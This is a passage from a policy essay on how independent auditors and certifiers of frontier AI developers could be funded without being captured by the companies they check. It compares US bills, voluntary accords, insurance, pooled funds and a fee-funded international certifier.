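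OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead without the government. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, as first reported in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models and reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Nobody has yet said how it would enforce its standards.

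Without a government supervisor, the plan loses much of what makes FINRA work. Brokers have to belong to FINRA, but three companies that set up their own authority could presumably leave it. The companies would also have created the body that approves their auditors. Rivalry might help a little, since each company would like the others to face strict checks. But all three would gain from rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

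The White House then tried voluntary pledges. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December.

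The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Stan notes that the accord gives no date for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies will hire the auditors themselves and can drop one they find too strict. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

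### What the bills would let developers buy

Several American bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit or certify AI developers. The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require the largest developers to use one. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have made certification optional and given certified developers protection from lawsuits. Connecticut enacted a pilot in May. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares the three and finds that developers would typically choose and pay their verifier under each.

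| | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is its status? | Before Congress | Failed in 2026 | Begins 1 July 2027 |
| Who approves verifiers? | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The state attorney general | The consumer protection department, up to five |
| Who selects the verifier? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
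| What does a certificate earn? | Compliance with the law, but no protection from lawsuits | A shield from liability for harm | Help in court, short of a full shield |

The FRONTIER Act would have large AI developers hire the organizations that check them. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety rules. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an IVO to judge whether those rules are good enough. The IVO would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

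For the yearly audit, the bill forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill does not state these bans for IVOs, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to license only applicants who have shown they are independent of the AI industry.

An IVO would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This would prevent one form of certification shopping, in which a developer collects several reports and shows only the best. The developer would also have to publish each report, with some redactions. But the rules on IVOs would not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO before the next report.

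The bill makes an IVO immune from suits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A practical reason for this is that a verifier with 30 employees could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and the threat of such a claim might keep good firms out of the market. Still, with so little liability, an IVO's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had given a warning that the developer ignored.

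The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This could become a back-check, but the bill does not require a different IVO to do it or set how often it should happen. The bill's registration fees for developers would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to find other money to supervise the IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, discusses this weakness. The bill would also stop states from adding their own audit rules. Illinois's legislature has passed a bill that requires outside audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

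A verifier under SB 813 would have sold something more valuable, which was protection from legal claims. If a developer expects to pay $200 million in damages over ten years, a certificate that prevents those claims is worth up to $200 million to it, even if no customer trusts the certificate. Credit ratings had a similar value when banks could buy only highly rated bonds. The greater the legal benefit of a certificate, the more a developer gains by finding a verifier that will grant one.

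Connecticut's law offers less protection, and so creates less temptation. Fathom, the non-profit that wrote the model legislation for IVOs, also favours limited protection. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, a court would presume that a certified company had met a heightened standard of care, but an injured person could still prove otherwise. Lawsuits could then reveal that a certificate had been issued carelessly. Connecticut has also ordered an evaluation of its pilot, which Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes as a test of whether private verifiers can ensure compliance with the state's AI and privacy laws.

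### The case for private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than its developers do, and that any technical rules legislators write will soon be out of date. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which government would set goals and license private regulators to compete to find the best way to meet those goals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) would let developers opt in to certification in return for protection from claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote it.

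Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank where Ball works, defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. He expects competition to reward good verifiers, since no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. He adds that a verifier doing biased or shoddy work would lose its licence.

Competition would probably produce quick and competent verifiers, but it would be less likely to produce strict ones, because a thorough assessment takes longer and costs more. Under Hadfield's scheme, government would address this by holding verifiers accountable for results. That could work for frequent harms, such as leaks of private data, because officials could soon compare the records of different verifiers' clients. It works badly for catastrophes. If each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, there is about a 95 per cent chance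 that none will happen that year, and in that case officials could not use the year's results to tell careless verifiers from careful ones.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* partly accepts this. It calls for compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary certification for other harms, and says that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better. Yet Fathom has also praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers, although the bill deals with catastrophic risks and makes verification compulsory.

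### Separate budgets and common funds

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, want to divide the work into three parts with separate finances. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model. Developers would pay for shared testing tools. Research institutes and civil liberties groups would do the evaluations. Developers would also promise money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

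Funding standards separately would remove the conflict that the fish and forest labels have, in which a milder standard brings in more income. This should be affordable, since writing a standard costs far less than testing models against it. The plan is vaguer about who would pay the evaluators. If developers paid them, an evaluator would have reason to please developers before each agreement came up for renewal, as the FDA does with drug companies. Shared tools also influence results, because an evaluator cannot easily find a danger that the tools do not measure.

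A common fund would deal with the evaluators' pay more directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each large developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the assessors. Five companies would supply $50 million to $250 million a year, which compares well with the British institute's £66 million.

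This pooled payment resembles the arrangement that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. But the researchers in Gujarat found the money themselves, and a court had ordered the factories to have audits. A voluntary fund with five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its money if one left. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, provide the first money and bring the founders together. If it did, the developers would probably have a large say in the fund's first rules. There are also so few qualified assessors that rotation would soon bring the same ones back.

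Thomas would instead charge a compulsory levy to the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. Because the levy would be compulsory, payers could no longer threaten to withdraw, and more companies would share the cost. The payers and the developers would still overlap, however, since Google both supplies computing power and develops AI.

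### Grading the audit and checking the auditor

Brundage and colleagues focus on the quality of audits. They define four assurance levels so that outsiders know how much an auditor could see and how much it took on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, the auditor sees more internal information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole company as well as its models. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers now and level 2 soon for the most advanced, and say that nobody yet knows how to carry out levels 3 and 4.

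A buyer or an insurer would learn much more from the levels than from a simple pass. But the levels measure how thorough an audit was meant to be, and an auditor who depends on the client can still write a lenient report after seeing everything. To address this, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects company auditors. The new body could take away an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards.

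Such a body could repeat auditors' work without changing who pays them. It would need a compulsory charge like the one that funds the accounting board, since developers could withhold voluntary payments. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company, including payment by insurers, levies and a pool run by a regulator, but recommend none of them because there is too little evidence. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from a larger audit market, so their caution about payment is more convincing than their case for more audits.

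### Letting insurers choose

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the risk and would pay more in claims if its assessment was too lenient. In another essay, the Institute compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who installs fireproof walls gets no reward for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains whenever a fire does not spread.

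Unlike any of the plans for IVOs, insurance would reverse the checker's incentive. Shipping gives some support for this, since insurers' contracts help keep owners with reputable classification societies. But the *Erika* and the *Prestige* were also insured, and AI is harder to insure than ships.

Insurers know little about the risk because they cannot see which models their clients use or whether promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a way to verify clients' security. An insurer may even prefer not to check, since one that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing can face a claim itself, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* notes. Insurance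 Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that American insurers have had standard forms for excluding AI from their policies since January 2026.

Insurers may also be unwilling to pay for audits that reduce the risk of the largest disasters, because their policies cap what they pay out. In a hypothetical example, an AI accident would do $50 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the insurer's policy pays at most $2 billion. A $10 million audit would halve the risk. It would prevent $25 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. A law could require the audit anyway and let the insurer choose the auditor, which would keep the choice away from the developer unless the developer owned the insurer.

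### Government examiners first

Public employees could do the first assessments, with private verifiers added later if there were enough good ones. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants something close to this, a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a model from its first day. In a smaller step, a House committee advanced a bill in June to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

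Government examiners would not need the developers' business, and a law could give them access that no company could withdraw, but they would be hard to hire. Thomas says a good AI engineer earns around $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. He also points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so an examiner might be independent of the companies but still fear the White House. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its newest models, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules.

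A small government team could still check private verifiers, as port inspectors check classification societies. If five developers were large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, they would receive at least ten reports a year, and CAISI could repeat part of the work behind two or three of them. European port inspectors can compare societies using thousands of results, but CAISI would have only a few. Its checks would therefore be more likely to find a danger that a verifier had missed than to prove that the verifier was lenient.

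## Could an international AI certifier live on developer fees?

Frontier developers could easily afford to pay for an international certifier. But about five companies would supply most of its income, and most of them are based in the United States, whose president rejects global regulation of AI. The certifier could probably live on fees only if many governments required any developer selling AI in their markets to pay the certifier and give it access to models. Those governments would also have to pay for some of the work themselves.

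### What would it certify?

An international body could certify a model, a company or a country's regulation. A certificate for a model would state that one version of it had passed certain tests. But developers often change models after release, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that one-time certification fails for systems that keep changing. The body would have to repeat its examinations, and could charge for each one.

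A certificate for a company would cover its procedures, such as how it protects models from theft and who can stop a release. It would stay useful when a model changed, but a company with good procedures can still release a dangerous model. The company would probably pay a yearly fee.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of developers. States would create an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would license developers and large data centres. The international body would not normally inspect developers itself, because its inspectors might learn technical secrets and pass them to rival states.

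Trade measures would give the certificates force. Member states would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to write both restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments often fail to punish one another for breaking agreements, because each prefers to leave the burden to others. Under this rule the punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to change its own law to avoid imposing it. But if one large market left, others might soon drop the restrictions too.

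Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. Still, the example shows that governments will let outsiders audit their regulators when access to foreign markets depends on it.

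If the certifier assessed countries instead of developers, governments would pay it dues or audit fees, and developers would pay their national regulators. The certifier could have nearly 200 payers instead of five, and no developer could threaten to withhold its income. But it would still take money from the governments it assessed. If dues followed the UN's scale, the United States would owe 22 per cent, and its regulation would be among the most important to assess. Trager and colleagues also suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI industries a greater say on the governing board, so that they have a reason to join.

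One part of the plan could bring in money from developers. A small state could ask the international body to inspect its firms, which would cost the state less than building its own agency. The body could bill the state, which could pass the cost on to the firms. This would probably raise little, since most frontier developers are in large countries that would do their own inspections. The plan's four main design choices concern standards, monitoring, incentives and governance, not funding.

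### What governments and developers asked for in 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It called for compulsory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI reached certain capability levels.

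The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China was on the first list. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*.

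The leading American developers also want international standards, but they want the United States in charge. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three favoured independent testing and an American-led body, but disagreed about the government's role in it. In September, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (Reuters, 2026) reported a similar call from OpenAI.

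On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation on safety standards. A day earlier, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). An American-led body might suit him better, but Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

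Nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed a further statement in Paris on 9 November. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or SpaceX. In the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Developers now mostly decide who may test their models, so that promise may not change much. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

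Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration says who would pay for an international certifier or for the evaluations. When developers promise to "support" an evaluation, they could mean money, access or both. The September call also says countries in every region should have access to trusted evaluation, which would cost money that developers have little commercial reason to spend.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) recommend that national systems pay government AI institutes and outside auditors from a mixture of public money and industry fees. They found that in nine American auditing systems, public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly harm outsiders and a few companies dominated the market. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. They describe how existing systems divide the work, but did not measure which systems work best.

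Komaitis opposes a single global overseer and prefers a network of institutions, like the separate bodies that manage the internet's standards and addresses. A network would spread expertise and could survive the failure of any one institution. But if each institution could issue certificates and depended on fees, developers could shop around for the most lenient one.

### The case for fees

Supporters of developer fees can argue that the fees would be small relative to what developers spend on AI. Suppose a certifier costs $100 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, paying $20 million each. The FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would cover only companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Even for a company at that threshold, $20 million would be 0.6 per cent of its average annual AI spending.

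The premise is sound, but it concerns only whether developers can pay. A company that can easily afford the fee will not leave to save money. If it threatens to leave, it will almost certainly be because it dislikes a verdict, which is a more dangerous reason than cost. A flat fee of $20 million would also keep out newcomers, so the fee should depend on how much computing power a developer uses for training.

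Supporters can also argue that fee income grows with the workload. If developers submit twice as many models, the certifier gets twice as much money and can hire more examiners without waiting for 30 parliaments to approve a bigger budget. This is an advantage in a field that changes quickly.

However, much of the certifier's work would bring in no application fee, such as investigating accidents, improving the tests and watching for developers that submit nothing. Its income would also fall if development slowed down. OpenAI says it will argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. If developers paused for a year, a certifier funded by application fees would lose its income just when governments needed it to check that everyone had paused. A yearly charge on every large developer would largely solve this.

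The third premise is that no single government could leave the body short of money by withholding its dues. That is true of WIPO because its many fee payers are spread over many countries. It is much less true of a certifier whose payers are mostly in one country, because that country's government could order them to stop paying. The certifier would then lose a larger share of its income than any state can withhold from the UN.

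### The case against fees

The most obvious objection is that the certifier would depend on a few developers, each supplying a fifth of its income. But a large payer has power over that income only if it can stop paying. If a treaty made the fee compulsory and governments collected it, a developer unhappy with a verdict would still owe the money. More companies could also share the cost. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, national regulators would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and governments could charge the operators of these too, though some of the largest operators are themselves developers.

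Critics also object that developers control the access and expertise that a certifier needs. Komaitis warns that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate them.

This is a weak argument against fees in particular, because a body funded entirely by taxes would have the same problem. Fees could help by paying for the certifier's own experts and computers, but they would have to be high. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for AI audits. A good AI engineer can earn roughly $1 million a year, so $100 million would pay for 100 engineers for a year and leave nothing for computing power. Fees also wouldn't give the certifier access that developers have the right to refuse, so the law would have to require that access.

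A strict certifier might also drive developers to more lenient states. The Metals Company has already asked the US government for permission to mine seabed that the International Seabed Authority controls. An AI developer could similarly move its headquarters or train its models in a country outside the treaty.

A certification requirement would work only if the developer's profit in member states exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose the certifier's conditions would cost a developer $3 billion a year, and it needs the certificate to sell in those countries. If it earns $8 billion a year in profit there, it will comply, wherever it has its headquarters. If it earns only $2 billion, it will leave. The treaty would therefore need members with large markets. Enforcement would also be harder than in shipping, because a port can detain a ship, while people can use a foreign AI model over the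 internet.

The last objection is that governments side with their own firms. They want the jobs, taxes and military advantages that AI may bring, and may see a ruling against those firms as an attack by their rivals. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a split that would worsen such suspicions.

This is probably the hardest objection to answer, but funding the certifier through state dues would not answer it either. The governments with the most to protect would then also be among its largest contributors. The best remedy is for other governments to act on the certifier's findings on their own. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from an Egyptian airport after a Russia-bound airliner crashed. It did not need Egypt's consent or a vote in an international organisation, because it controlled which planes flew to its own airports.

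### Five payers or 50,000

The table compares two invented certifiers, each of which gets $100 million a year from equal fees and has no other income.

| | Five developers | 50,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee for each payer | $20 million | $2,000 |
| Income after one payer leaves | $80 million | $99.998 million |
| Extra charge on each remaining payer to fill the gap | $5 million | 4 cents |
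| Reserve needed to replace one payer for two years | $40 million | $4,000 |
| Reserve needed to cover all spending for two years | $200 million | $200 million |

A certifier with five payers could build the $40 million reserve by charging each of them an extra $2 million a year for four years. Until then it would be vulnerable to losing a payer, and developers might object to paying to cover the risk that a rival leaves.

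A deposit would work faster. If each developer paid two years' fees in advance when it joined, the certifier would start with $200 million, enough to operate for two years without income. A developer that stopped paying would lose its $40 million deposit, which would replace its fees for two years. That would give the certifier time to find new money or reduce its work in an orderly way. The certifier's managers might still want the developer back, because the deposit would eventually run out.

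If a recession cut applications by a fifth, the certifier with 50,000 payers would lose $20 million, the same amount that a certifier funded by five developers would lose if one left. It would also be a different kind of organisation, because a $2,000 fee might pay for a day or two of work. That is enough to check the paperwork of a company that builds a product on someone else's model, but far too little to examine a frontier model.

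The certifier could charge those smaller companies a little more and use the surplus to examine frontier models, much as WIPO uses patent fees to pay for other work. But thousands of small businesses would then subsidise checks on some of the richest companies in the world. The small businesses would have good reason to complain, and their governments would probably listen.

### A design to test

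In a more promising design, the certifier would get most of its money from developers and the rest from states. Suppose it again costs $100 million a year. Each of five developers pays $10 million a year, plus $2 million for each model it submits. If each submits two models a year, developers pay $14 million each, or $70 million in total. Member states pay the other $30 million. Each developer also deposits $28 million, equal to two years' fees.

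| Term of the design | What it would help prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty fixes the fees | A developer bargaining over its own bill | Developers lobbying the states that vote on the fees |
| Developers pay before the result | A reward for passing a particular model | Hope of fees from later models |
| All payments go into a common fund | An examiner depending on one developer's payments | The fund depending on five companies |
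| The certifier assigns the examiners | Certification shopping | Examiners hoping for a job with the developer |
| Deposits create a reserve | A sudden financial crisis | A boycott of more than two years |
| A second team repeats some tests | Leniency that nobody notices | A danger that both teams miss |
| States pay part of the cost | Complete dependence on developers | States falling behind with their dues |

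The yearly charge would make up half of the budget, and developers would owe it even if they submitted no models. If no developer submitted a model for a year, the certifier would lose $20 million of its $100 million budget. If it charged only for examinations, it would lose $70 million in such a year.

The common fund and the random assignment of examiners would matter most if the certifier hired outside laboratories. In Gujarat, both measures were part of the package that made auditors more honest. But random assignment would add less for frontier models than it did in Gujarat, because so few teams can examine them.

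States should pay for the work that developers would most like to influence, such as writing the standards and back-checking examinations. If the certifier examined ten models a year and a second team repeated two of the examinations at full cost, the back-checks would cost $4 million. The rest of the states' money could pay for accident investigations and help for poorer countries.

Developers could still influence the standards through their expertise. OpenAI, for example, supports Appia, an effort to write detailed specifications for outside assessments of AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the specifications should let national and international institutions trust each other's work. Shared specifications would save an international certifier from repeating every national test, but developers would have an interest in which dangers they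 left out.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a developer's most important model fails the certifier's examination, and each month of delay costs the company $1 billion in sales. The certifier has no immediate financial reason to approve it anyway, because the developer paid for the examination in advance and will owe the yearly charge whether or not the model passes. But the developer could lose ten times the certifier's yearly budget in a single month, so it could afford to spend far more on lawyers and lobbying than the certifier could spend defending its decision.

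The developer might also have a good argument against a test result. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A second team, paid by the states, should therefore repeat the disputed tests. The certifier should publish its criteria in advance and as much of the results as security allows. It should charge no more for a retest than the work costs, so that it doesn't profit from failing models.

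A merger between developers would cause a slower problem. If two of the five merged and the yearly charge was the same for every company, the certifier would lose $10 million a year. If the charge depended on the computing power used for training, the merged company would keep paying both companies' charges. Including examination fees, it would pay $28 million, or 28 per cent of the certifier's budget, and would have more influence over the certifier than either company had before.

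The treaty could prevent this by capping the share of the running budget from any one company. With a cap of 15 per cent, the merged company would still pay $28 million, but $13 million would go into a reserve that the certifier's managers could not spend on ordinary work. Member states would have to replace that $13 million in the running budget. The European Union has a similar but looser rule on ship inspectors' dependence on a single client.

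A developer that pays on time but refuses access is harder to deal with. The certifier can refuse the certificate without losing money, but it cannot force the developer to grant access. Partial access may be more dangerous than none. If a developer let examiners question a model but not see how it was trained or what the company's own tests had found, the certifier would be tempted to certify the model on that evidence, especially if it had already passed other models on similar terms. The treaty should list the minimum access for each kind of certificate, and member states should keep uncertified models off their markets.

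The refusal might come from the developer's government, and it might have a serious reason. A body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Trager and colleagues would have the home country's regulator inspect secret material. For setting standards, they suggest methods the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to handle secret intelligence, such as private briefings for a few trusted officials. This would protect secrets, but the certifier would have to trust a regulator that might favour its own country's firms.

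Fees are least suited to free open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download and run. A developer that gives its model away has no sales from which to pay a fee, though it may be a rich company that earns its money elsewhere. A charge based on computing power would still apply to such a company. If a university or charity trained a large model, the states' contributions could cover the cost of certifying it.

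The timing of the examination matters more for downloadable models. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards, a risk the Paris Declaration acknowledges. The certifier would have to examine the model before publication, both with and without its safeguards. After publication, outside researchers could repeat many of the tests on their own copies without asking permission, so the certifier's results would be easier to check than for any other kind of frontier model.

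Trade measures would work less well, since a model that is free to download doesn't pass through customs. Member states could forbid companies to use an uncertified model in the products they sell, but a criminal who wanted the model for an attack would ignore the rule.

Finally, a state might forbid its firms to pay. If it hosts three of the five developers, the certifier would lose $42 million a year. If the state also stopped paying its own dues, assumed to be 22 per cent of the states' share, the certifier would lose another $6.6 million, and its income would fall from $100 million to $51.4 million. The three developers' deposits would replace their fees for two years, provided that the certifier kept the money where that state could not seize it.

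Other member states could try to collect the charge from the developers' local subsidiaries, as they collect taxes. The developers' home government might respond with tariffs, which small countries would struggle to withstand. This case is less far-fetched than the others because President Trump has already rejected global regulation and most of the likely payers are American. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries could start without the others. That group would have to plan from the start for the possibility that few developers would pay.

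The remaining states could afford to replace the money. If 30 countries shared the $48.6 million, each would pay about $1.6 million more a year on average. States would then provide 72 per cent of the budget, so the certifier would no longer be funded mainly by fees. It could buy access to the three developers' released models and test them as any customer can, but it still could not see their unreleased models or internal records unless their government changed its mind.
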